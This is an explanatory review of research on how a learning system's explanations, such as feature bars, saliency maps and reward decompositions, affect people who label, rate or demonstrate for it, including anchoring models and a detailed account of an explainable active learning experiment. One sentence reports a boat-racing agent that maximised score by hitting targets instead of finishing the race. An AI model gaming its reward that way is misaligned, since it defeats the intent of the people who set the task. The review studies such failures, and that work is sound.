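# How explanations from learning agents affect the people who teach them

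## How people teach learning systems, and what a system can explain to them

Many machine learning systems depend on people for part of their training. A clerk marks emails as spam, a homeowner shows a robot where the plates go, or a reader picks the better of two chatbot answers, and the system adjusts in response. The person who gives a learning system labels, rewards, corrections, demonstrations or preferences is its teacher. In the simplest set-ups, the system shows the teacher little more than a question, a pair of buttons or perhaps an accuracy figure.

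Some systems also give the teacher explanations, which here means anything they show about why they act or predict as they do, or about what they have learned so far. An explanation might be a bar chart of the reasons for one prediction, or a recording of a robot at work. The teacher gives the next input with the explanation in view, and may trust the system more or less because of it, answer differently, or tire sooner.

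### The teaching loop

Teaching of this kind runs in a loop: the system acts or makes a prediction, the teacher responds, and the system updates before acting or predicting again. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, break the middle of the loop into smaller steps. One of their running examples is a household robot learning its new owners' habits. Suppose the robot puts a cup on the wrong shelf and the owner presses a button. The interface records the press, ties it to a target (that one action, or the whole tidying run) and converts it into a form that can update a reward model, the system's estimate of what the owner wants. Further training then shifts the robot's behaviour towards actions that score well under the new estimate.

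The owner's feedback depends on more than the cup. Metz and colleagues describe a "feedback state" that includes what the teacher knows, how tired the teacher is, and what information the interface provides. An explanation is part of that information, so it may change how the same person responds to the same cup.

In interactive machine learning, the teacher can see how each input changed the model and adjust the next one. Someone who labels a thousand emails and never sees the resulting filter is also teaching a system, but cannot adjust to what it learns.

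### Reinforcement learning on a nine-square board

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent chooses actions in sequence and learns by trial and error from the scores it receives. At each step, the agent is in some state (its situation), takes an action, enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the immediate outcome. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Saulières (2026) gives the usual definitions of value and Q-value in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward if it follows its policy. A Q-value is the total reward it can expect if it first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy.

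A gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board and has to reach a charger in the top-right corner. The simplest reward scheme described in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives the agent −1 for each time step and 1 for reaching the goal. If the final move earns 1 instead of −1, the shortest route, which takes four moves, earns −1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −2, while a six-move detour earns −4. Under the best policy, a square next to the charger has a value of 1, a square two moves away has a value of 0, and the starting corner has a value of −2. From a square next to the charger, stepping onto the charger has a Q-value of 1. Stepping back has a Q-value of −1, because the robot receives −1 and lands on a square with a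 value of 0.

The robot starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts one estimate after every move:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the new state, $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards (1 on this board) and $\alpha$ the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and every estimate starting at 0, the first step onto the charger raises that action's estimate to 0.5 and the second raises it to 0.75. The higher estimate feeds into the estimates for squares further back only on later visits. This does not take long on a board of nine squares, but in practical applications the basic methods can need millions of samples, which is one reason to bring in a teacher.

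Another reason is that a reward function may leave out something people care about. If there is a wet patch on the centre square, four of the six shortest routes to the charger cross it, but the reward scheme above rates all six alike. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a well-known case on a larger scale, in which an agent drove a boat in a race and its highest-scoring policy was to hit special targets along the track instead of heading for the finish.

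### The forms teaching takes

A teacher could deal with the wet patch in several ways. The simplest is to give a label, which is an answer about one case, such as "this square is wet" or "this email is spam." Teachers who label data are called annotators, and they usually train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, rather than an agent.

Evaluative feedback is a signal that an action was good or bad, as when the robot rolls onto the wet square and the teacher presses "bad". Some systems add this signal to the reward they already have, and others, including the prominent framework TAMER, use the teacher's signal alone. According to *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021), TAMER learns a function $H(s,a)$ that predicts the teacher's feedback for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest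 prediction. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because the framework assumes that the teacher has already considered the long-run consequences. However, people respond late, and a "bad" may refer to the last step or to everything since the start. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss this as part of credit assignment, the problem of working out which action a signal belongs to.

With a corrective action, the teacher tells the agent what it should have done, such as moving right instead of up. The agent learns which move was better, which it couldn't learn from "bad" alone, but the teacher has to know what a good policy would do.

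A preference label records which of two behaviours or answers the teacher judges better. The teacher might watch two rollouts, which are recordings or live runs of the agent following its current policy, and pick the one in which the robot stays dry. Preference labels dominate the fine-tuning of language models. Metz and colleagues point out that people therefore often treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a synonym for learning from preferences, but they consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to communicate. For example, the label doesn't show whether the teacher liked the chosen run for being dry or for being short.

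In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, here by steering the robot to the charger a few times. The learner can copy the moves, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would make those moves sensible. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) write that reward as a weighted sum, $R(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$. The features $\phi$ measure aspects of the situation, such as distance to a laptop, and the weights $\theta$ represent how much each feature matters to the teacher.

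Suppose the teacher steers the robot around the wet patch twice and straight through it once. The teacher may not care about wet wheels, in which case the true weight is near zero, or may care a great deal but have been watching the charger while driving through the patch. Merker and colleagues represent attention to each feature with a separate parameter, $\beta_i$, and point out that when $\beta_i$ is close to zero, any weight for that feature fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot therefore has to ask the teacher, because it cannot tell from the demonstrations alone which explanation is right.

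### Learners that choose their questions

Active learning is training in which the model selects which cases the teacher labels, so that it can perform well with fewer labels. The most common method is uncertainty sampling, which selects the case where the model's prediction is least certain. If a spam filter gives one email a 97% chance of being spam and another a 52% chance, it will select the second. Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, note that algorithms measure uncertainty in different ways (entropy, confidence, margin), though with only two categories these measures all select the same email.

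Learning systems can ask about more than labels. In earlier work that Ghai and colleagues review, robots also asked which features mattered or requested a demonstration, and people were more receptive to the questions about features. Ghai and colleagues also criticize developers for testing active learning algorithms mostly on simulated annotators who never make mistakes, whereas people make labelling errors even in simple perceptual judgements. Uncertainty sampling also fills the annotator's queue with borderline cases.

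Coactive learning has a wide meaning and a narrow one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced it as a model in which a system and a user work toward good results for the user. The system presents an answer $y$ in a context $x$, and the user returns an answer $\bar{y}$ that is somewhat better, $U(x,\bar{y}) > U(x,y)$, but need not be the best one. The system never observes the utility $U$. In their search example, an engine ranks documents A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D, so the engine can infer that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure feedback quality by $\alpha$, the fraction of the gap between the presented answer and the best answer that the user's response closes. If every response closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap, the system's average shortfall shrinks in proportion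 to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. They tested their assumption about feedback on recorded searches by 16 students. The ranking inferred from clicks was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%, so even ordinary browsing provided usable feedback.

Ghai and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for active learning in which the annotator sees the model's prediction and corrects it where necessary. This narrower sense is more useful for experiments on explanation because it lets researchers separate the effect of seeing the model's prediction from the effect of seeing its reasons. Explainable active learning also shows the annotator those reasons, and Ghai and colleagues compared it with active learning that shows only the prediction and with active learning that shows neither.

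### What a system can show its teacher

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explaining agents and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a particular sequence of events, or the whole policy. The type of explanation matters for teaching because a person judging one move can use a reason for that move, but a person deciding when training is finished needs some picture of the whole policy.

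Feature importance is the usual way to explain a single prediction. Ghai and colleagues' classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $80,000 a year. For each person, it multiplies every attribute by its learned weight and shows the five largest products as bars, green for those that push the prediction up and red for those that push it down. A separate bar shows the starting point, which is strongly negative because most people earn less than $80,000. In their example, most of the attributes push the prediction up, occupation most of all, but the negative starting point keeps it below $80,000. An annotator who saw only the five attribute bars would not be able to tell why the prediction was so low.

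For agents that take in images, a saliency map brightens the parts of the picture that most affect the agent's output. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made saliency maps by altering the scene of a simple strategy game, such as by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the agent's predicted rewards changed.

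They also showed those predictions directly, split by type. If an agent learns a separate forecast for each kind of reward, the total is the sum of the parts, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, and a viewer can compare the parts as bars. In the board example, suppose the robot loses 5 points for wet wheels and is standing in the middle of the bottom row. Going up through the centre and going right to the corner both have a travel forecast of −1. The wetness forecast is −5 for going up and 0 for going right, so the totals are −6 and −1, and the bars show that the robot turns right only because of the difference in wetness.

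In an experiment with 124 people who were not AI specialists, only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than a group that saw neither. The bars also revealed a flaw that was not visible in the agent's play. The agent attacked friendly units only when it had no alternative, but it often predicted heavy penalties for harming them even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants mentioned this, all of whom had seen the bars. Participants watched an agent that had finished training and gave it no feedback, so the experiment tested how well they understood the agent, not whether explanations helped them teach it.

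A display can also misrepresent the system behind it. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cautions that saliency maps are calculated separately after training and may not be faithful to the model, whereas the agent learns decomposed reward forecasts during training and acts on them. In its user studies, the forecasts helped people work out an agent's preferences, while an earlier study had found little benefit from saliency maps. But the two methods were tested in separate studies, and the questions about preferences suited reward forecasts rather well.

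That work combined the forecasts with a policy summary, which is a selection of short clips of the agent's behaviour that people can watch instead of hours of footage. Summaries and rollouts show what the agent does, but viewers have to infer why.

Other displays show the state of the learning. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) gave people training TAMER agents information about the agent's uncertainty or its performance. A teacher can use the uncertainty to decide where to focus, and the performance to see whether earlier teaching helped.

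A robot can also describe the gap in its knowledge in words. Merker and colleagues built a system that measures how much each feature varies across a teacher's demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so wide variation suggests that they neglected it. The system compares the variation with simulated examples of attended and neglected features and picks the set of neglected features that fits best. It then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account.

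All of these displays leave something out. Metz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility. An accurate account of a model is of little use to a teacher who cannot read it, but filtering the account to make it readable also makes it less complete.

### When the teacher does the explaining

This literature also uses "explanation" in the opposite sense, because in some systems the teacher explains to the learner by adding a reason to a label or to a "good" or "bad". These reasons may make the learner more accurate, but studies of such systems do not show how a person reacts to a system that explains itself. In explanatory interactive learning, explanations go in both directions, since the teacher sees the model's reasons and corrects them.

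EXPAND, a method introduced in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), is a clear case of a teacher explaining to an agent. The teacher judges an action as good or bad and marks the regions of the image that matter for the decision, such as the cars and lanes in a driving game. Training blurs everything else and pushes the agent to make the same predictions for the blurred and original images. Guan and colleagues report that agents needed over 30% fewer human signals, but most of the experiments used a simulated teacher. Their small test with people used the driving game Enduro, with three training runs per method. In at most 30 minutes of interaction, teachers gave an average of 2,026 judgements with marked regions, against 2,405 without, and the agents that received the marks learned better. Guan and colleagues interpret the modest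 drop as a sign that marking adds little effort. However, an object detector had already outlined most of the candidate regions, which must have helped, and the number of responses doesn't measure how tiring they were to give.

Karalus and Lindner extended TAMER so that a teacher who gives negative feedback can add what would have been good instead. In a board task, the addition could concern the action ("moving right would have been better here") or the state ("moving up would have been fine from the corner"). These additions helped agents learn faster, mainly early in training. Extra examples that were correct but unrelated to the current situation helped less, so the gain did not come only from more data. Only the additions about actions remained effective when the experimenters made the feedback less reliable. The teacher in all of these runs was a trained program, and Karalus and Lindner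 acknowledge that they did not consider the mental load such feedback would put on a person.

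## Why an explanation could help or mislead a teacher, and how the effect is measured

Explanations could help mainly by showing a teacher where the learner goes wrong, so that the teacher can use the next label or correction there instead of on something the learner already does well. The main worry is that many explanations also show the teacher the system's own answer and give reasons to accept it.

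### Aiming feedback at the learner's gaps

The clearest formal argument that explanations can help a teacher comes from machine teaching, where the teacher is usually an algorithm that knows the right answer and picks training examples to get the learner there quickly. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) considers a teacher that cannot look inside the learner but can give it short exams. The teacher uses the learner's answers to build a copy of it, works out which example would bring the copy closest to the right answer, and gives that example to the real learner.

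Suppose a learner predicts a number from two features, using the weights 2 and 0, and the right weights are 2 and 1. The teacher tests the learner by asking for one prediction with only the first feature present and another with only the second. The answers, 2 and 0, are the learner's weights. An example that involves only the first feature would teach nothing, because the learner's error on it is zero, so the teacher picks examples that involve the second. A teacher who picked at random would waste some examples on the first feature alone. Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a teacher that tests the learner always speeds up learning compared with one that gives it random examples.

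How well this works depends on what the learner reveals. If it outputs numbers or probabilities, the teacher can recover its weights exactly by asking as many well-chosen questions as there are features. If it outputs only "yes" or "no", the teacher can recover the weights only approximately, and also needs their overall size, because doubling every weight leaves all the labels unchanged. That is a reason to show teachers a model's confidence as well as its prediction. However, the algorithmic teacher is given the target and the learner's update rule, and it can solve systems of equations. A person looking at a bar chart has only a rough idea of the target and probably doesn't know the update rule. The proof shows that information about the learner is useful, but not how much of it a person can use.

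### Feedback depends on the policy the teacher sees

People adjust their feedback to suit the learner, even when it explains nothing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions described it as already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and participants watched examples of all three before starting. After every step they rated the dog on a slider, which the researchers scored from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (highest reward).

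The dog was fictitious and followed a script. In the first two runs, the "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, the "alright" dog took a safe detour and the "good" dog took the best route. In the third run, all the dogs took the detour. Everyone therefore rated the same first move from the same square in that run, but their ratings differed. The average was 9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

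MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, which compares an action with what the agent would normally do:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

For example, suppose the robot stands in the middle of the bottom row of the nine-square board. Going up through the wet patch is worth −6, and going right is worth −1. Going left, back to the corner and then around by the dry left side, is worth −3. If the robot normally goes up, a step to the left has an advantage of −3 − (−6) = 3 and deserves praise. If it normally goes right, the same step has an advantage of −2 and deserves criticism. If it normally goes left, the advantage is 0.

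The dog experiment only partly fits this account. Under this account, people whose dog had always taken the detour would have rated its first step near zero, but they gave the lowest average rating of the three groups. Their ratings also did not differ reliably from those of people whose dog had just got worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that earlier behaviour changes feedback, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the method, describes feedback as a comparison between recent behaviour and the policy the trainer wants. That would explain why a dog whose behaviour was mediocre but unchanged got low ratings.

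Explanations matter here because this kind of feedback depends on what the teacher believes the learner's policy is. In the dog experiment, teachers formed that belief partly from the instructions and examples, before training began. MacGlashan and colleagues note that a teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner to give exact advantage feedback, and that in practice teachers estimate the policy by watching. An explanation could improve that estimate if it is accurate, or worsen it if it is misleading.

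Better-informed feedback still has to suit the algorithm that receives it. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage and adjusts the policy directly, and compared it with TAMER, which treats feedback as a score for the action itself. In one test they taught a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then moved forward, because one reward was less than it had come to expect for staying and so lowered its estimate of that action's value. An explanation that convinced a teacher that the robot had learned to stay and now needed only light praise could therefore make a TAMER robot behave worse. Under COACH, any reward for staying strengthens that behaviour. However, Shah, Halpern and colleagues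 (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three plausible kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

### Overload, distraction and anchoring

An explanation gives the teacher more to read before each answer. Merker and colleagues argue that showing people many features when only a few matter adds mental load and degrades their feedback. Their robot filters out features that look irrelevant before it asks about any. Such overload should make teachers' answers slower or more careless.

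An explanation can distract the teacher by changing where they look. If a saliency map highlights the charger while the robot rolls into the wet patch, the teacher may judge the robot's heading and not notice where its wheels are. Ghai and colleagues review a related study of robots that ask questions, in which a constant stream of queries made annotators less aware of what was happening around them.

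Anchoring is the pull of a judgement towards an answer seen beforehand, which here is the model's own. A simple model gives a sense of how much it could matter. Suppose a teacher working alone labels a case correctly with probability $a$, the system's prediction is correct with probability $m$, and the two are independent. With probability $w$ the teacher copies the prediction instead of judging the case. Then

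$$\text{label accuracy} = (1-w)\,a + w\,m$$

After 20 practice trials, Ghai and colleagues' participants matched census records on about 65% of the cases that a newly started model selected, so $a = 0.65$ is realistic. The starting models were 50–55% accurate, so we can set $m = 0.50$. The copying rate, $w = 0.3$, is a guess. With these values, accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.605.

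The overall drop is small, but accuracy falls further on cases the model gets wrong, from 0.65 to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, because copying the model's answer in those cases always produces a wrong label. A correct label in these cases would correct the model's mistake. The teacher now leaves out 30% of the corrections he or she would otherwise have made, and instead gives labels that confirm the mistakes.

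With a better model ($m = 0.80$), copying raises overall accuracy from 0.65 to 0.695, because the model is now right more often than the teacher. Accuracy on the model's mistakes doesn't depend on $m$, so it stays at 0.455, and 30% of the teacher's corrections are still lost. Someone who checked only the overall quality of the labels would conclude that showing the prediction had helped.

In the model so far, teachers copy correct and incorrect predictions at the same rate. Explanations could help by making that copying selective. Suppose $m$ stays at 0.50, and the reasons on screen lead teachers to copy 50% of correct predictions and only 10% of incorrect ones. The average copying rate is still 30%, but accuracy rises to 0.825 when the prediction is correct and falls only to 0.585 when it is incorrect. The average is 0.705, which is higher than the 0.65 of a teacher working alone. Much of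 the disagreement over explanations in teaching is about whether people can use the reasons to tell good predictions from bad ones, or whether the reasons just make every prediction more persuasive.

### Why the model's answer is often a coin flip

In active learning, $m$ is the model's accuracy on the cases it selects to show the teacher. With two categories, uncertainty sampling selects predictions close to 50%, like the spam filter's 52% email. If the model's probabilities are accurate, such a prediction will be right about 52% of the time. This applies to mature models too. Ghai and colleagues' later-stage models classified about 80% of a separate test set correctly, but they still selected the cases they were least certain about. Using $m = 0.80$ would suit a teacher who checks randomly chosen predictions from such a model.

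The argument has limits. A model trained on two examples may be badly calibrated, so the predictions it makes with 52% confidence may not be right 52% of the time. A small pool can also run out of borderline cases.

The teacher's own accuracy changes as well. Ghai and colleagues' participants who never saw a prediction were right 66.7% of the time with the early model and 54.2% with the later one, because the later model selected harder cases. In the formula, copying changes accuracy by $w(m - a)$. If $a$ is 0.54 and $m$ is 0.50, copying 30% of the time lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the teacher was already close to guessing.

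The weakest assumption here is that the teacher's and the model's errors are independent. People and classifiers may get the same unusual cases wrong, such as a well-paid farmhand. If so, teachers are right less than 65% of the time when the model is wrong, and anchoring has fewer corrections to remove. The formula for overall accuracy still holds if copying happens at random, but people probably copy more when they are unsure. Suppose they would have been right on only half of the 30% of cases they copy. With $m = 0.50$, copying then leaves overall accuracy at 0.65. If the teacher's and the model's errors are otherwise unrelated, accuracy on the model's mistakes still falls from 0.65 to 0.50, so even this more sensible kind of copying loses corrections.

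### What the usual measures capture

Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire. Ghai and colleagues used eight statements, each rated on a five-point scale. Four were about the model's qualities, such as its capability and predictability, and four were about willingness to rely on it. The alternative is a delegation choice, in which the teacher either lets the model label the next hundred customers or continues labelling them. Questionnaire answers have no consequences for the teacher, so they may not predict what someone would do when mistakes are serious. A delegation choice has real consequences, but people may delegate because they are bored rather than because they trust the model. Satisfaction needs a separate question because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

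More trust is good only if the model is good enough to justify it. Trust calibration means that trust rises and falls with the model's quality. Ghai and colleagues tested it as an interaction between explanation and model quality. If average trust rises from 2 for a weak model to 4 for a strong one when teachers see explanations, and from 3 to 3.5 when they don't, the interaction is (4 − 2) − (3.5 − 3) = 1.5. The interaction measures how much more trust responds to quality with explanations than without, but not whether the level of trust is right, since a group could respond sharply and still trust both models too much. Uncertainty sampling complicates the test because it selects mostly borderline cases at both stages, so a model that has improved a lot on ordinary cases may look little better on the cases teachers see.

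Agreement is the share of cases in which the teacher's label matches the model's prediction. It is easy to count, but people and models often agree by chance, so any claim about anchoring needs a baseline from people who never saw the predictions. In Ghai and colleagues' study, these participants matched the early model's predictions 55.0% of the time and the later model's 47.9% of the time.

Wrong agreement, in which the teacher accepts an incorrect output, is closer to the harm. Ghai and colleagues express it as a share of all agreements, which makes it depend on the model's accuracy as well as on the teacher. The anchoring model shows how far the measures can diverge:

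| Model accuracy and copying rate | Label accuracy | Agreement | Share of agreements that are wrong | Share of model errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, no copying | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50, copying 0.3 | 0.605 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.545 |
| 0.80, no copying | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.80, copying 0.3 | 0.695 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.545 |

Teachers copy equally often in the second and fourth rows, but the share of agreements that are wrong drops from 0.42 to 0.15 because the better model makes fewer errors for them to accept. Only the last column measures how teachers respond to errors separately from how many the model makes.

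Label accuracy and wrong agreement can only be measured against a correct answer, and many preferences don't have one. Metz and colleagues suggest asking about the same item more than once and checking whether the answers vary. This measures consistency, which anchoring can increase, because a teacher who defers to the same wrong prediction twice will give the same wrong answer twice. Metz and colleagues also point out that bias is difficult to estimate when human feedback is the only source of reward, and propose comparing the feedback with a set of items labelled in advance.

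The goal of teaching is learner improvement, the gain in the system's performance after teaching, but an explanation affects it only indirectly. When Ghai and colleagues simulated teaching with perfect labels, accuracy rose quickly at first and had levelled off by about 200 answers. They expected 20 more answers to add 10–20 percentage points at the start but far less later, when even a large difference in feedback quality might not show up in accuracy.

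The choice of learner can also affect improvement much more than the choice of teacher. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) compared pairs of students and teachers on mathematics, programming, linguistics and grid puzzles. Differences between students accounted for 80–96% of the variation in improvement between pairs, and differences between teachers for 1–13%. Even so, a given student's accuracy after ten attempts was on average 9–16 percentage points higher with the best teacher than with the worst. So a study of teaching should compare conditions on the same learner, or on learners that start out equally good.

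A measure of an explanation's effect should also account for time, because an explanation that improves each label may reduce the number of labels a teacher gives. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this by giving participants seven three-minute rounds on each of two interfaces for preference labels. The interface for exploring groups of behaviours led to policies with an average reward of 1043, against 648 for the one that showed pairs, and it produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. Because the time was fixed, these results reflect how long each interface takes to use, but the final reward doesn't show which part of the interface made the difference.

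Workload is the mental effort of teaching. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which asks people to rate, for example, how mentally demanding a task was. Ghai and colleagues used two of its items. These ratings depend on memory and describe only the task the researchers set. Merker and colleagues asked for three demonstrations per task in every condition, so their questionnaire could not measure any reduction in workload from a robot that needed fewer.

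Time is a more objective measure, but a quick answer may come from a clear explanation or from a teacher who has stopped reading. Ghai and colleagues made participants wait at least 10 seconds before each new case, which would hide the fastest acceptances. Counts of feedback signals are also ambiguous. Several studies found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that the cause could be tiredness or the learner's improvement.

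### How large an effect a study can detect

Many of these experiments are small. For two groups of $n$ people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{2/n}$$

in standard deviations of the measure. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. With 12 people per group, as in Ghai and colleagues' experiment, the result is about 1.1 standard deviations, and slightly more if one corrects for the small sample. With 119 per group it is 0.36. Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many people.

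If every teacher has a true accuracy of 65%, as in the anchoring model, and labels 20 cases, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10.7 percentage points. A study with 12 teachers per group could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points. The model's drop from 65% to 60.5% is only 4.5 points, so detecting it would take nearly 90 teachers per group, or more if they differ in skill.

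Ghai and colleagues had each person teach both an early and a later model. This helps in studying change because each person is compared with themselves, and the formula then applies to the variation in those changes. Differences between subgroups are harder to detect. Splitting groups of 12 by domain knowledge leaves about six people in each subgroup, and the smallest detectable difference between two groups of six is 1.6 standard deviations. A null result from such a study is weak evidence that explanations have no effect. A significant result also calls for caution, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample, and large estimates are often exaggerated.

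### Simulated teachers, fictitious learners and live ones

A simulated teacher is a program that gives whatever feedback its designers specify. Researchers can use one to test how a learning algorithm would respond to a certain kind of input, but not whether an explanation would lead a person to provide that input. Merker and colleagues make this point about their own simulations, which could test whether targeted demonstrations improve a robot's reward estimate but not whether people can turn an explanation into useful demonstrations. Their simulated teachers also ignored every feature the robot hadn't asked about, whereas the researchers expect that a real person might only pay less attention to those features. In the anchoring model, the designers of a simulated teacher choose $w$ themselves, so they can use the simulation to study the consequences of anchoring but not to measure anchoring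 in people.

A fictitious learner reverses the arrangement, with real teachers and a learner that follows a script. The script let MacGlashan and colleagues show everyone the same step and attribute the difference in ratings to what came before it. Researchers can also set exactly how often the system is wrong, and so measure how many errors people accept. But the dog would have taken the detour in the third run whatever feedback people gave with the slider, so an experiment like this can show that feedback changed but not whether the change would have helped a real agent.

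With a live learner, the teacher's answers change the system and so affect what the teacher sees next. Only a study with a live learner can capture this whole loop, including mistakes that build on each other. But every teacher ends up with a different learner, which adds noise to comparisons between groups. Live demonstrations also depend on who does the teaching. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to train a real robot to perform five behaviours, each in under two minutes, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which training strategies the algorithm was designed for.

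Ghai and colleagues combined the approaches. Their models retrained after every label, so participants taught a model that changed as they worked. For the later stage, the researchers answered the first 200 questions automatically from the census records, and participants answered the next 20. Everyone therefore judged a mature model built entirely from correct labels. A model trained on 200 answers from anchored teachers might have been worse, and so might its explanations to the next teacher.

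## The explainable active learning experiment

The experiment in which Ghai and colleagues introduced explainable active learning provides the most direct evidence on whether a model's explanations anchor the person teaching it. But the experiment was small, and the researchers analysed the same data in two ways, reaching different accounts of anchoring and opposite conclusions about workload.

### Three groups and two models

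Thirty-seven people from Mechanical Turk finished the study. One failed both attention checks, which left 36 for the analysis, 12 in each of three groups. Eleven reported no knowledge of AI, 19 reported knowing basic concepts, and six reported knowing or having used AI algorithms. Participants earned $4 for 20 to 40 minutes of work, plus $2 if their answers were among the 10% most accurate.

Participants were to help build a system that would sort a company's customers by whether their income was above or below $80,000. Each customer's profile listed their age, type of employer, years of education, marital status, occupation, race, gender and weekly work hours. The profiles and the right answers came from an old census survey, and the $80,000 threshold is the survey's $50,000 converted from 1994 to 2019 prices.

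The plain active learning group saw only the profile and chose an income bracket. The coactive group also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The explanation group saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five attributes that influenced it most, judged the prediction, and then rated the model's rationale. The coactive and explanation groups could comment on their judgements, and the explanation group could also comment on the rationale. The explanation group therefore had more to read and do, so a difference between it and the coactive group could come from seeing the chart or from rating it.

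Everyone taught both an early and a late model, in random order, answering 20 questions for each. The early model started from two labelled cases, and the late one also had the 200 correct answers. Both were logistic regressions, which convert the weighted sum behind the bars into a probability. The researchers chose logistic regression because it retrains quickly and makes each bar an actual term in the sum. Explanations for more complex models are often approximations, but these bars were exact, so if they misled anyone, it was not by misdescribing the model's reasoning.

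Participants first practised on 20 cases and saw the right answer after each one. They could also consult a document that listed, for each value of each attribute, the chance of earning more than $80,000. After every ten cases they saw how often their answers had matched the census, feedback that most annotators don't get. The task was still hard. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, answered only 75% of the early model's queries correctly, compared with about 65% for the participants.

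### Labels, agreement and learning

| Model and group | Labels that agreed with the model | Correct labels | Model accuracy after teaching | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, plain | 55.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% | +13.7 |
| Early, coactive | 58.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% | +11.7 |
| Early, explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% | +11.8 |
| Late, plain | 47.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% | +0.1 |
| Late, coactive | 55.8% | 58.8% | 80.8% | +0.2 |
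| Late, explanation | 60.0% | 55.0% | 80.3% | −0.2 |

Teachers improved the early model much more than the late one (p < 0.001), but the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved either model. This is only weak evidence that they taught equally well, because the groups were small and 20 more labels could add little to the late model. The models also learned only from the labels, not from the ratings or comments, so the explanations could help a model only by changing how someone labeled a case.

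Participants in all three groups labelled less accurately with the late model, whose questions were harder (p < 0.001). *dopanim* (2024), which introduced a dataset of look-alike animals labelled by many people, provides separate evidence that uncertainty sampling picks harder cases. In ten simulations of active learning, the images selected by uncertainty sampling had taken people almost a second longer to label, on average, than images selected at random.

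In both stages, agreement with the model was lowest in the plain group, higher in the coactive group and highest in the explanation group. If the plain group's agreement is the baseline $g_0$, then in the anchoring model of the previous section a copying rate of $w$ raises agreement to

$$g = g_0 + w\,(1 - g_0)$$

For the early model, this gives copying rates of about 7% in the coactive group and 18% in the explanation group. For the late model, the rates are about 15% and 23%. By these estimates, the explanations added 8 to 10 percentage points of copying beyond what the predictions alone caused. All four rates are lower than the 30% assumed earlier, and they are very rough. Each group gave each model 240 labels, so the difference for the early model is between 140 agreements in the coactive group and 151 in the explanation group, or less than one extra agreement per person.

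Copying at these rates would lower overall accuracy only slightly. If the early model was right about half the time on the cases it selected, copying 18% of its predictions would reduce a teacher's accuracy from 66.7% to 63.8%. The explanation group's 63.3% is close to that, but the coactive group, which should have lost less accuracy, scored 62.1%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

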